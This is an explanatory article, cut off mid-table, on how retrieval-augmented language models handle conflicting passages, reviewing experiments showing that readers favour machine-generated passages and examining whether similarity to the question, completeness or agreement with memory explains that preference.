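# Language models' reliance on machine-generated evidence, and how similarity and relevance can outweigh source reliability

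## How a language model answers from documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. Chatbots that search the web work this way. The documents often disagree, and the answer then depends on which of them the model follows. Experiments since 2023 suggest that models tend to follow passages written by language models, and that search programs tend to rank such passages higher. It is less clear whether the cause is machine authorship itself or something that usually comes with it, such as a close match with the question.

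### From question to answer

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. The system it describes has a retriever, which scores and ranks documents for a question, and a reader, the language model that answers from the passages it receives. The retriever came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020).

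Before taking any questions, the researchers cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into about 21 million passages of 100 words and ran each through an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers called an embedding. A second encoder turns each question into a list of the same length. A passage's score is the dot product of its list and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results.

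$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $p$ is the passage, and $E_Q$ and $E_P$ are the two encoders. The few highest-scoring passages go to the reader. For a question about a "bad guy", one of them might be a sentence about the actor who played "the villain Sauron". BM25, an older method that matches keywords, would have trouble finding this sentence because it doesn't contain "bad guy", but the encoders can place "villain" close to "bad guy". On Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, the top 20 passages included the right answer for 78.4% of questions with the encoders and 59.1% with BM25.

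Karpukhin and colleagues trained the encoders on pairs of a question and a passage that answers it, raising the score of that passage and lowering the scores of others. For some datasets nobody had marked the right passage, so they used BM25's highest-ranked passage that contained the answer. The score has no term for who wrote a passage, who published it or whether it is true. This omission matters little in an encyclopedia with editors but can matter a lot on the open web.

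Lewis and colleagues then joined each passage to the question, let the reader work out how probable each answer was given that passage, and added up the results:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the question, $z$ is a passage, $y$ is an answer, and $p(z\mid x)$ is computed from the retriever's dot product. The formula therefore gives more weight to passages that match the question better. Many later systems have no explicit weights. They put the top passages and the question together in the input of a general-purpose model. The model still does some weighing internally, but researchers have to infer it from the answers.

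A model can also answer without documents, using its parametric knowledge. This is what it can answer from training alone, and it is named after the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On Natural Questions, an 11-billion-parameter model without documents answered 34.5% of questions correctly, compared with 44.5% for the system of Lewis and colleagues, whose reader had only 400 million parameters. Their system used parametric knowledge as well as documents. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, it still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Training can also supply some of what documents would provide. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), which aims to address the storage and computation that RAG adds, trains a separate memory so that a model without documents imitates the predictions it would make with them.

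### Passages that a model writes for itself

The search step is optional. Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate rather than Retrieve*, replaced it with a second use of the language model. One prompt tells the model to "Generate a background document to answer the given question"; another gives it that document and asks for the answer. In their basic experiment the same model, InstructGPT, did the writing and the reading, so no new information entered at any point. Scores rose all the same, as the percentages of exactly matching answers show:

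| What InstructGPT had in its input | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| A passage from the dense retriever | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| A passage that InstructGPT wrote | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |

According to Yu and colleagues, the gain arises because writing a document is close to what the model did in training, so it draws out more of the model's stored knowledge. Generated passages are also easier to use. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" the retriever's first passage mentioned a religious festival at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, from which a reader has to infer the answer. The generated passage began with the statement that Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia.

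Because a model generates the passages instead of retrieving them, they can be out of date or invented, and ten passages on one question tend to repeat each other. Among smaller reader models trained on ten passages per question, the best version with generated text beat retrieval on TriviaQA and WebQuestions. It lost on Natural Questions, 45.6% to 50.1%, mainly because many answers there depend on the date.

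Retrieved and generated passages fail in different places, so it makes sense to supply both. In tests by Yu and colleagues, this hybrid approach scored on average 5.7 points above retrieval alone and 4.4 above generation alone. An ordinary RAG system can become a hybrid unintentionally, because a retriever that searches the web will bring back some pages that language models wrote.

### When the evidence disagrees

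A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between two passages, or between a passage and what the model learned in training. A 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which *MillStone* (2025) and *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) both follow, also includes cases where a model answering from memory gives different answers when the same question is reworded.

Early work concentrated on documents against memory. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the right answer and swapped that answer for another of the same kind. A sentence on the First World War now had the United States declaring war on Taiwan. They then asked whom the US fought, and computed how often the reader kept to the answer it had memorised:

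$$M_R=\frac{p_o}{p_o+p_s}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer (Germany) and $p_s$ the share with the substitute (Taiwan). Readers trained on Natural Questions went back to the original up to 20% of the time, and readers trained on a set of news questions up to 75%. The ratio rose with model size. Later models lean the other way. *MillStone* summarises a 2024 test with 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence, in which models proved highly receptive to outside evidence, though they preferred evidence that agreed with what they had learned. Once models mostly follow their documents, the choice between documents matters more.

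Two passages can conflict without either being false. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that give opposite answers to the same question. One page says that coral snakes live in Africa, referring to Old World species, while another lists only the range of an American species. Pages on the Florida panther disagree because some describe its decline and others its more recent recovery.

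### Five properties of a passage

Suppose someone asks, "When does the town library close on Saturdays?" A clerk typed the correct answer on the library's website: "The town library closes at 4 pm on Saturdays." Each row below changes one thing about that sentence.

| Property | Changed version | What stays as it was |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | "The town library closes at 6 pm on Saturdays." | Topic, wording apart from the hour, clerk, website |
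| Similarity to the question | "The reading rooms shut at four at the weekend." | It still answers the question, truly; same clerk and website |
| Relevance | "The town library holds its chess club on Saturdays." | Just as many words in common with the question; true; same clerk and website |
| Authorship | The original sentence, but a chatbot drafted it | Every word, and the website |
| Source reliability | The original sentence, on a forum full of outdated posts | Every word, and the human author |

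Source reliability, or how often what a source publishes is true, is easy to confuse with the correctness of a single passage. A generally reliable source, such as a library's own website, may show last year's opening hours for a week while a forum post gives the right ones.

The Taiwan swap tests the property in the first row of the table, though it does not isolate that property perfectly. When Longpre and colleagues had people grade a sample of their main type of substitution, 84% of the altered passages read fluently, compared with 98% of the originals. In ordinary text, the properties are much harder to separate. A model that writes a passage in reply to a question will normally stay on topic and reuse the question's words, as InstructGPT did with Zeus. That passage will differ from one from Wikipedia in at least three rows of the table at once.

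Research on people separates trust in a message from trust in its source. A visitor may accept "6 pm" as a library's closing time because the library's site is usually right, which is a judgement of the source, but reject "4 am" on any site because no library closes then, which is a judgement of the message. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) traces the study of source credibility, meaning attitudes towards whoever a message comes from, to work by Hovland and Weiss in 1951. Early studies gave people conflicting reports from newspapers, radio and television and asked which they believed. Later studies distinguished presumed credibility, which rests on general assumptions (a public office probably knows its own hours), from reputed credibility, which rests on what third parties report.

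A language model can make the first kind of judgement only if it has some information about the source, and it often has little. Wan and colleagues imitated a common set-up by giving their models the text of each page without its address, date or headings.

### Measuring similarity and predictability

The simplest measure of similarity is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either text.

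$$J(q,p)=\frac{|Q\cap P|}{|Q\cup P|}$$

$Q$ and $P$ are the sets of words in the question and the passage. The library question and the original sentence share five of their twelve distinct words, which gives a score of 0.42. The false "6 pm" sentence and the chess club sentence also score 0.42. The true paraphrase about the reading rooms scores 0.07.

BERTScore tries to compare meaning as well. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it for judging translations, where word overlap misleads: next to "people like foreign cars", two standard overlap measures rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore gives every token (a word or part of a word) an embedding that depends on its context, finds for each token the closest one in the other text, and averages. With the question $q$ as one text and the passage $p$ as the other,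 and with all vectors scaled to length one:

$$R=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{i\in q}\max_{j\in p}\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{p}_j,\qquad P=\frac{1}{|p|}\sum_{j\in p}\max_{i\in q}\mathbf{q}_i^{\top}\mathbf{p}_j,\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In theory the scores run from −1 to 1, but in practice they fall within a narrow range, so a small difference between raw scores can be large relative to that range. Zhang and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average score $b$ of randomly paired sentences from each score and dividing by $1-b$. If $b$ were 0.80, raw scores of 0.85 and 0.90 would become 0.25 and 0.50.

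The retriever's dot product is a third measure, and Wan and colleagues use the dot product from a different retriever to measure relevance. This is a reasonable stand-in, since that retriever was trained to give high scores to passages that answer questions. But the score still measures how close two texts are, and a passage can score well without answering the question.

Perplexity does not involve the question. It expresses how unpredictable a text of $N$ tokens is to some language model:

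$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of one in twenty, the text's perplexity is 20. Machine-written text usually has lower perplexity than human text. Perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, and Wan and colleagues used the medium-sized version of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### When following a cue is a mistake

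Researchers who write that models "over-rely" on something don't all mean the same thing, and neither of the two standards described here measures lost accuracy. Longpre and colleagues objected to models answering from memory. They wanted the answer "Taiwan" because they judged answers by whether they agreed with the passage, even if the passage was false. Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on relevance. They used contentious questions that often have no agreed answer, and compared the models with what earlier studies found people care about.

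Where questions have known answers, we can apply a stricter test of whether a reader over-relies on a cue, which is whether it follows the cue more than the cue's link with truth justifies. Some reliance on relevance is clearly justified, because a passage about the chess club cannot give the closing time. Reliance on machine authorship can be justified too. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) gathers questions for which exactly one of two passages, one retrieved and one generated, led the reader to the right answer. With GPT-4 as both writer and reader, the generated passage was the right one in 1,120 cases from Natural Questions, and the retrieved passage was the right one in 763. A reader with no other information should therefore always pick the generated passage, and would be right in 59% of these cases.

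A high rate of following generated text is therefore not by itself an error. It becomes one if the reader failed to use something in the passages that could have exposed the 763 exceptions, or if the rate stays high when the writer gets worse. When the much weaker Llama2-7b was the writer and GPT-4 was still the reader, the generated passage was right in 600 cases and wrong in 1,627, so a reader that always chose it would be wrong nearly three times in four.

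## The experiment that set generated passages against retrieved ones

The counts of 1,120 and 763 come from an experiment on what a model does when a generated passage and a retrieved one lead to different answers. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* began with a fault in hybrid systems. A model answered some questions correctly with a Wikipedia passage alone, but incorrectly once the researchers added a generated passage. To find out why, they tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. These models are now several generations old and their scores are out of date, but the design still matters because later disagreements are about which factors it controlled.

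### Building the conflicts

The researchers took 12,367 questions from Natural Questions and 20,150 from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and paired each with two passages. One was the top Wikipedia result from Contriever, a retriever that compares embeddings, and contained 100 words plus the article's title. The other came from a language model asked to generate "a background context from Wikipedia" for the question.

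Without a target length, the models often wrote more than 250 words, and a longer passage might be favored simply for its length. The researchers therefore included a target length in the prompt. GPT-4 followed it closely, but for the other models the researchers tried several targets and kept the passage closest in length to the retrieved one. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's passages averaged 108.0 words and the retrieved ones 107.3.

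The reader then answered each question twice, once with each passage alone, and the researchers applied two filters:

- Each answer had to appear word for word in its passage, so that they could trace it to that passage and not to the model's memory.
- Exactly one of the two answers had to be correct, meaning that it matched one of the dataset's accepted answers.

When GPT-4 both wrote the generated passages and answered the questions, 1,883 of the Natural Questions items (about 15%) remained after filtering. In 1,120 of these, called "generated-right", only the generated passage led to the correct answer. In the other 763, called "retrieved-right", only the Wikipedia passage did.

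In the last step, the reader received both passages in random order and answered again. One TriviaQA question asked which city was the capital of Pakistan between 1959 and 1967, while Islamabad was being built. The accepted answer is Rawalpindi, and the Wikipedia passage said that the capital "was first shifted temporarily to Rawalpindi in the early 60s". The generated passage began by saying that the capital in those years was Karachi. GPT-3.5, which had written that passage, answered "Karachi".

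The two filters make such errors easy to interpret. The reader answered every retrieved-right question correctly when it had only the Wikipedia passage, so if it gets one wrong with another passage added, that passage caused the error.

### Measuring which passage the reader followed

The final answer can match the one that the reader gave with the generated passage alone, the one it gave with the retrieved passage alone, or neither. If $\rho_{\text{gen}}$ and $\rho_{\text{ret}}$ are the shares of final answers that match each, then

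$$\mathrm{DiffGR}=\frac{\rho_{\text{gen}}-\rho_{\text{ret}}}{\rho_{\text{gen}}+\rho_{\text{ret}}}$$

The score runs from −1, where the reader always follows the retrieved passage, to 1, where it always follows the generated one. A perfect reader would score 1 on questions where only the generated passage is right and −1 on questions where only the retrieved passage is right.

On one set of 457 retrieved-right questions, GPT-3.5 gave the generated passage's answer 67.83% of the time and the retrieved passage's answer 12.91% of the time:

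$$\frac{67.83-12.91}{67.83+12.91}=\frac{54.92}{80.74}\approx 0.68$$

A score of 0.68 means the reader followed the wrong passage about five times as often as the right one. The remaining 19% of answers matched neither passage, and DiffGR excludes them. A reader that followed the wrong passage 84% of the time and the right one 16% of the time would also score 0.68, so it helps to look at the shares as well as the score.

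### What the four models did

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each model read its own passage next to the one from Wikipedia.

| Writer and reader | Natural Questions, generated-right | Natural Questions, retrieved-right | TriviaQA, generated-right | TriviaQA, retrieved-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.34 | 17.69 | 94.57 | 19.09 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.85 | 14.94 | 94.14 | 18.52 |
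| Llama2-13b | 90.22 | 18.64 | 92.12 | 20.28 |
| Llama2-7b | 70.77 | 21.51 | 81.17 | 22.16 |

Each model would score 100% in every column if its input contained only the correct passage. On Natural Questions, adding the incorrect passage lowered GPT-4's score by less than nine points when that passage was retrieved and by more than 82 points when it was generated. When only the retrieved passage was correct, GPT-4 repeated the generated passage's wrong answer 74% of the time. Llama2-7b did worse than the other models on questions where only the generated passage was correct, mainly because it often gave an answer that matched neither passage.

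The order of the passages made little difference on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5's DiffGR on retrieved-right questions was 0.70 with the generated passage first and 0.67 with the retrieved passage first. Order made more difference on TriviaQA, where the scores were 0.68 and 0.56, but GPT-3.5 still strongly favoured the generated passage.

### Agreement with what the model already knows

A passage GPT-4 writes will often contain the answer it would have given from memory. An apparent preference for generated text could therefore be a preference for evidence that agrees with parametric knowledge. Xie, Zhang and colleagues had already reported the second kind of preference in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023).

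The researchers asked a model a question without giving it any documents, then had it write background information supporting its answer. They then replaced the answer with a different one and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the replacement. Asked who produced the film *The Cardinal*, for example, a model wrongly named Martin Ransohoff and described his career. The opposing passage supported the correct answer, Otto Preminger. A separate program checked that each passage supported its answer. The model under test then chose between its remembered answer, the opposing answer and "uncertain".

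When the models saw only opposing passages, they almost always gave up their own answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer 8.9% of the time against two opposing passages, and ChatGPT 3.7%. These figures are memorisation ratios, a measure that Longpre and colleagues introduced, and they leave out "uncertain" replies. Passages made by simple word swaps had changed models' answers much less often. If a passage gives "London" as the capital of the USA but still mentions the Washington Monument, models tend to answer Washington. Xie and colleagues think that such incoherence explains why earlier studies found models so resistant to opposing evidence.

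The models behaved differently when one passage supported their remembered answer and another opposed it. A model with no preference would keep its answer half the time. On PopQA, GPT-4 kept its answer 65.4% of the time, and about 80% of the time for the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues call this a strong confirmation bias, but it varied across their eight models. ChatGPT kept its answer only 43.0% of the time and Vicuna-7B 45.9%, so both slightly favored the opposing answer. The other five fell between 51% and 59%. On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, the models kept their answers between 50% and 87% of the time. For some models, the order of the passages mattered more than agreement with memory. On PopQA, Llama2-7b kept its answer 33% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 83% when that passage came last.

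The instructions may matter too. Xie and colleagues told the models to answer from the given evidence, at least in the tests with only opposing evidence. *FutureBench* (2026), a newer framework for testing conflicts between documents and memory, includes a prompt that warns the model that the context "may or may not be accurate" and tells it to prefer its own knowledge if the context seems wrong.

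In the main tests of Xie and colleagues, language models wrote the passages on both sides, so the results cannot show a preference for machine text over human text. They do raise the possibility that agreement with memory explains the results in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*. That paper checked this by asking each reader the questions again without documents and keeping only the retrieved-right questions for which the reader's memory, the Wikipedia passage and the generated passage gave three different answers. This left 457 of GPT-3.5's 857 questions on Natural Questions (the set in the worked example above) and 342 of GPT-4's 763.

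The preference did not consistently shrink, as it should have if the readers had been following the generated passage because it agreed with their memory. GPT-3.5's DiffGR rose from 0.66 to 0.68, and Llama2-13b's fell from 0.60 to 0.58. GPT-4's fell from about 0.62 to 0.56 on Natural Questions but rose from about 0.63 to 0.69 on TriviaQA. Every reader returned to its remembered answer in fewer than 4% of cases.

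Agreement with the remembered answer is therefore not the main cause. The influence of everything else a model may have learned is harder to rule out, because one short reply is a narrow measure of memory. When Xie and colleagues showed models background text that the models had written themselves, the answer changed in 2% to 17% of PopQA cases, depending on the model. A model may have partly learned two answers, give one in a short reply and write a passage supporting the other. That passage would still draw on the model's training, even though the filter would classify it as conflicting with memory.

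### Passages from other models and other retrievers

Passages by a different writer are less open to this objection. The researchers tried every pairing of the four models and built a new set of conflicts for each. These are the DiffGR scores on the retrieved-right part of Natural Questions, again limited to questions where memory gave a third answer:

| Reader | GPT-4 wrote | GPT-3.5 wrote | Llama2-13b wrote | Llama2-7b wrote |
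|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama2-13b | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

All sixteen scores are positive, so the preference extends to text that the reader did not write. The researchers also concluded that models usually lean most towards their own passages, with Llama2-7b as the exception. The table fits that conclusion, but poorly on TriviaQA, where both GPT-3.5 and Llama2-13b leaned most towards passages by Llama2-7b. The questions also change from cell to cell, which weakens the comparison. Whether a question counts as a conflict depends on what the writer wrote and how the reader interpreted it, so a difference between two cells may come from the questions rather than the authorship.

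Poor search results could also have put the Wikipedia passages at a disadvantage. The researchers tested this with Llama2-7b by replacing Contriever's results, first with results from BM25, the keyword method, and then with passages people had marked as containing the answer. DiffGR was 0.50 with Contriever, 0.51 with BM25 and 0.47 with the human-chosen passages. Even at 0.47, the model followed the wrong generated passage almost three times as often as the right one from Wikipedia. Such a small change is not very surprising, since the filters had already removed any retrieved passage that failed to produce the right answer by itself.

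### Passages that stop in the middle

Retrieval systems usually cut articles into blocks of fixed length, so a retrieved passage may begin or end halfway through a sentence. A model that writes a passage to a requested length normally finishes what it started. To see how much this matters, the researchers gave the generated passages the same defect. They let the model write at length, then cut the text down to the size of the retrieved passage. In one version they cut it wherever the word count ran out, and in the other at the end of a sentence. DiffGR on the retrieved-right questions changed as follows:

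| Generated passage | GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | Llama2-13b, Natural Questions | Llama2-13b, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written to length | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Cut at the end of a sentence | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Cut wherever the count ran out | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage about seven times as often as the retrieved one. Cutting the text mid-sentence reduced this to a little under three times as often. Cutting at a full stop had nearly the same effect, so broken sentences can't explain much of the drop. The researchers attribute it to a loss of what they call semantic completeness. A passage written to length introduces its subject, develops it and concludes, but a shortened one ends before reaching its point.

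This explains more than half of Llama2-13b's preference for generated passages on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. It explains about a third of GPT-3.5's preference on Natural Questions and only about a tenth on TriviaQA. Some preference remained in every case.

The shortened passages came from a different prompt, so they differ from the complete ones in content as well as in lacking an ending. The researchers tested only questions for which all three versions were about equally similar to the question. This separated the effect of completeness from their other explanation, that generated passages resemble the question more closely than retrieved ones do. They did not manage the reverse test, which would give readers complete Wikipedia passages, because they could not separate completeness from length and other factors. That test would matter more in practice, since people who run search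 systems can choose where to cut their documents.

### Whether "bias" is the right word

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* describes the preference as a bias and reports most of its analysis on the retrieved-right questions, where following the generated passage is always an error. But the model is not told which group a question belongs to, so its performance has to be judged on both groups together, against what it could have achieved by following a simple rule.

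GPT-4's accuracy over all 1,883 conflicts from Natural Questions follows from the sizes of the two groups and its score on each:

$$\frac{0.9134\times 1120+0.1769\times 763}{1883}\approx\frac{1023+135}{1883}\approx 61.5\%$$

GPT-4 thus did two points better than the rule of always picking the generated passage, which scores 59.5% and involves no judgement at all. The same calculation for each model gives these percentages:

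| Writer and reader | Natural Questions, fixed rule | Natural Questions, actual | TriviaQA, fixed rule | TriviaQA, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 71.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama2-13b | 51.9 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Llama2-7b | 50.7 | 46.5 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

These figures partly weaken the charge of bias, because GPT-4 favoured the kind of passage that was right more often. Adding the generated passage led GPT-4 to get 628 questions wrong that it had answered correctly with Wikipedia alone, but it also corrected 1,023 wrong answers. The fault that prompted the study is real, but the hybrid system still answered more of these questions correctly than GPT-4 did with Wikipedia alone.

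The readers also gained little from having both passages. GPT-4 had some ability to tell a good passage from a bad one. It sided with Wikipedia in about 199 of the 1,883 conflicts and was right in 133 of those, or two-thirds, although Wikipedia was right in only 41% of the conflicts overall. But it sided with Wikipedia so rarely that its total of correct answers barely changed. We can't tell from these totals whether it would have gained by doing so more often, since the cases in which it did so may have been the easiest ones.

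Some of the errors look avoidable. One TriviaQA question asks what the Allies in the First World War called the line that the Germans knew as the Siegfried Line. The Wikipedia passage gives the right answer, the Hindenburg Line. The generated passage says that the Allies called it the "Westwall" during the First World War, but then that Germany built it between 1936 and 1940. A careful reader could reject that passage from its dates alone. The researchers did not count how many of the wrong passages contained such a clue, so nobody knows how far above 61.5% a careful reader could have scored.

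The defence from base rates fails when the writer is weak, as when GPT-4 read passages written by Llama2-7b. In 669 of this pairing's Natural Questions conflicts, GPT-4's answer from memory matched neither passage. The generated passage was right in 124 of them and the Wikipedia passage in 545. On those 545, GPT-4 followed the wrong generated passage 62% of the time and the right Wikipedia passage 26% of the time, which is a DiffGR of 0.40. Even if it answered all of the other 124 correctly, its total would be only about 40%, compared with 81% for always following Wikipedia.

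GPT-4 hardly adjusted when a weaker model, Llama2-7b, wrote the generated passages. In the comparable set with GPT-4's own passages, the generated passage was right 43% of the time. When it was wrong and the retrieved passage was right, GPT-4 followed the generated one in 66% of cases. Llama2-7b's passages were right only 19% of the time, but GPT-4 still followed the generated passage in 62% of cases in the same situation. GPT-4 was not told which model wrote the passages. The success of its preference for generated passages when it had written them itself owed more to its skill as a writer than to its judgement as a reader.

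*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) makes a similar argument about conflicts between documents and memory. Most methods for handling such conflicts fix in advance which side should win, for instance by always trusting the document. The paper argues that a system instead needs a prior, an estimate of how likely each source is to be right, made before looking at the particular disagreement. Its benchmark keeps the question the same and changes only whether the supplied information is right, wrong, missing or mixed. A measure of how strongly the two sources disagreed did not show which was wrong. Similarly, if one passage gives Karachi and another gives Rawalpindi, the reader can tell that one is mistaken, but it needs a reason to trust one more in order to choose between them.

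### What the design leaves open

The readers saw one passage of each kind, but a search system usually supplies several, and the number of passages supporting an answer can outweigh other preferences. In tests by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 kept its remembered answer on PopQA 65% of the time when it saw one passage supporting that answer and one opposing it. The rate fell to 50% with a second opposing passage and rose to 91% when the extra passage supported the remembered answer instead. A single generated page among several good retrieved ones might therefore do less damage than the two-passage test suggests, while several generated pages that repeat one mistake might do more.

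The readers also weren't told where either passage came from and could only infer it from the text. In the printed examples, only the Wikipedia passage begins with a title, and neither passage names a publisher or an author. The experiment can't show what a reader would do if it were told that one passage came from an encyclopedia and the other from a chatbot.

A more serious limit is that the model that wrote the passages had seen the question. Most machine-written pages on the web aren't written to answer a particular user's question, and this difference may matter a great deal. In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write passages directly from a question and its correct answer. GPT-3.5 then preferred these passages in 86% of cases on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO, a collection of search queries,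 although it had shown little preference for its own paraphrases of human passages. The sample was only 100 passages, and Llama-2-70b did not share the preference, choosing the generated passages in 38% and 57% of cases. GPT-3.5, at least, seems to have favored the passages more because they were written for the question than because a machine wrote them.

The questions all had short factual answers, and the filters kept only those whose answer appeared word for word in the passage. The results may not apply to questions that need a longer explanation or a judgement, where a reader can combine two passages instead of choosing one.

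No published study seems to have repeated this design on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026), compares rewritten versions of the same documents instead of passages that contradict each other, and finds no preference for machine-written versions as such. Newer models may be better at detecting that a line from the First World War cannot date from 1936, or that two passages conflict. Until someone repeats the test on newer models, the figures for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are evidence about those models only.

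## Similarity and relevance to the question as cues

Suppose someone asks "Who designed the bridge?" and finds two passages that disagree. One reads "Smith designed the bridge." This passage and the question contain five distinct words in total and share three of them, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/5. The other reads "The crossing was the work of the engineer Jones." This passage and the question contain ten distinct words in total and share only "the", so their overlap is 1/10.

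Neither score depends on who designed the bridge. Swapping the two names leaves both scores unchanged, but a reader that always picks the passage with the higher overlap switches its answer from Smith to Jones. This reader would still do fairly well in an ordinary search, because most of the passages it has to reject are off topic. It becomes unreliable when both passages address the question but give different answers.

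### Word overlap in the conflict experiment

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* offers similarity to the question, along with completeness, as an explanation for why readers prefer generated passages. The researchers measured similarity with Jaccard overlap and BERTScore on the retrieved-right questions. A 100-word passage contains many words that a short question lacks, so they scored each sentence separately and kept the passage's highest score.

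On TriviaQA, the wrong generated passages had an average overlap of 0.37 with the question, compared with 0.18 for the correct retrieved passages. The BERTScores were 0.90 and 0.86, respectively. The difference appeared with all four models that wrote passages, including the weak Llama2-7b, so writing a passage that resembles the question doesn't require much knowledge of the subject.

GPT-3.5's passage that wrongly named Karachi as the capital of Pakistan scored 0.47, while the Wikipedia passage on Rawalpindi scored 0.16. Another question asked for the most successful UK solo artist in the USA. GPT-3.5's passage, which began by turning the question into a statement about Elton John, scored 0.69, while a Wikipedia passage about the singer Jay Sean scored 0.14. Both GPT-3.5 passages echoed the question, but only the one about Elton John was correct.

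To see whether the preference grows with similarity, the researchers calculated a gap for each question:

$$\Delta\mathrm{sim}=\frac{\mathrm{sim}(q,d_{\text{gen}})-\mathrm{sim}(q,d_{\text{ret}})}{\mathrm{sim}(q,d_{\text{gen}})+\mathrm{sim}(q,d_{\text{ret}})}$$

Here $q$ is the question, and $d_{\text{gen}}$ and $d_{\text{ret}}$ are the generated and retrieved passages. Because the difference is divided by the sum of the overlaps, overlaps of 0.2 and 0.1 give the same gap as overlaps of 0.6 and 0.3, one third. The gap for the Pakistan question is 0.31/0.63, or about 0.49. The researchers sorted the questions by gap, split them into five equal slices and computed DiffGR for each slice. Readers generally preferred the generated passage more strongly in slices with a larger gap.

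This is only a correlation. The researchers tried to vary similarity directly, but had trouble getting models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it. The slices therefore contain different questions, and their passages differ in more than overlap. High-overlap passages tended to state the answer outright, while low-overlap passages often required the reader to recognise a synonym or draw an inference. For example, the Karachi passage repeats the dates in the question, but the Rawalpindi passage mentions a temporary move in the early 60s, which the reader has to connect with those dates. A reader that preferred explicit answers would produce the same trend.

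The completeness test in the same paper gives another reason for caution. GPT-3.5's complete passages had an average overlap of 0.17 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.12 for the retrieved passages. The gap was much larger on TriviaQA (0.40 to 0.18), yet GPT-3.5's preference for generated passages was weaker there. Llama2-13b's gap was also wider on TriviaQA, but its preference was about equally strong on both datasets. The datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the similarity explanation, but something besides overlap must affect how strong the preference is.

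### Web pages that give opposite answers

Measuring the effect of similarity by itself requires changing it without changing the rest of the passage. Wan and colleagues came close to this with ConflictingQA, a dataset of conflicting web pages. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on disputed matters, such as "Are electric cars really green?" and "Do older people need less sleep?" GPT-3.5 turned each question into statements for both sides, and the researchers searched Google for these statements and took the top 20 results for each side. They kept a page only if GPT-4 and Claude Instant agreed on whether it answered yes or no.

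From each page, the researchers took the 512 tokens that the retriever TAS-B scored as closest to the question, and they dropped the page if this excerpt scored below a fixed threshold. Finally, they gave the model under test each remaining excerpt alongside a website with no text, and discarded the excerpt if the model's answer differed from the label. For the Llama 2 chat model, this left 238 questions and 2,208 excerpts averaging 365 words.

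In the main test, a model read one excerpt for each answer, with instructions to use only these texts and to reply with just "Yes" or "No". An excerpt's win rate is the share of contests in which the model's reply agreed with it:

$$\mathrm{WR}(p_{\text{yes}},q)=\mathbb{E}_{p\,\sim\,\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}}\big[\mathbb{1}[f(p_{\text{yes}},p,q)=\text{yes}]\big]$$

$\mathcal{P}_{q,\text{no}}$ is the set of excerpts that answer no to question $q$, and $f$ is the model's reply. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the reply is yes and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the opposing excerpts. Suppose an excerpt that links aspartame to cancer is paired with each of six excerpts that deny the link, in both orders, for a total of 12 comparisons. If the model replies "Yes" in nine of them, the excerpt's win rate is 0.75.

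Wan and colleagues compared win rates with six measurable features in five models: GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models with 13 billion parameters.

| Feature of the excerpt | Relation to win rate |
|---|---|
| Readability | None |
| Number of distinct words | None |
| Positive or negative tone | Small, and different from model to model |
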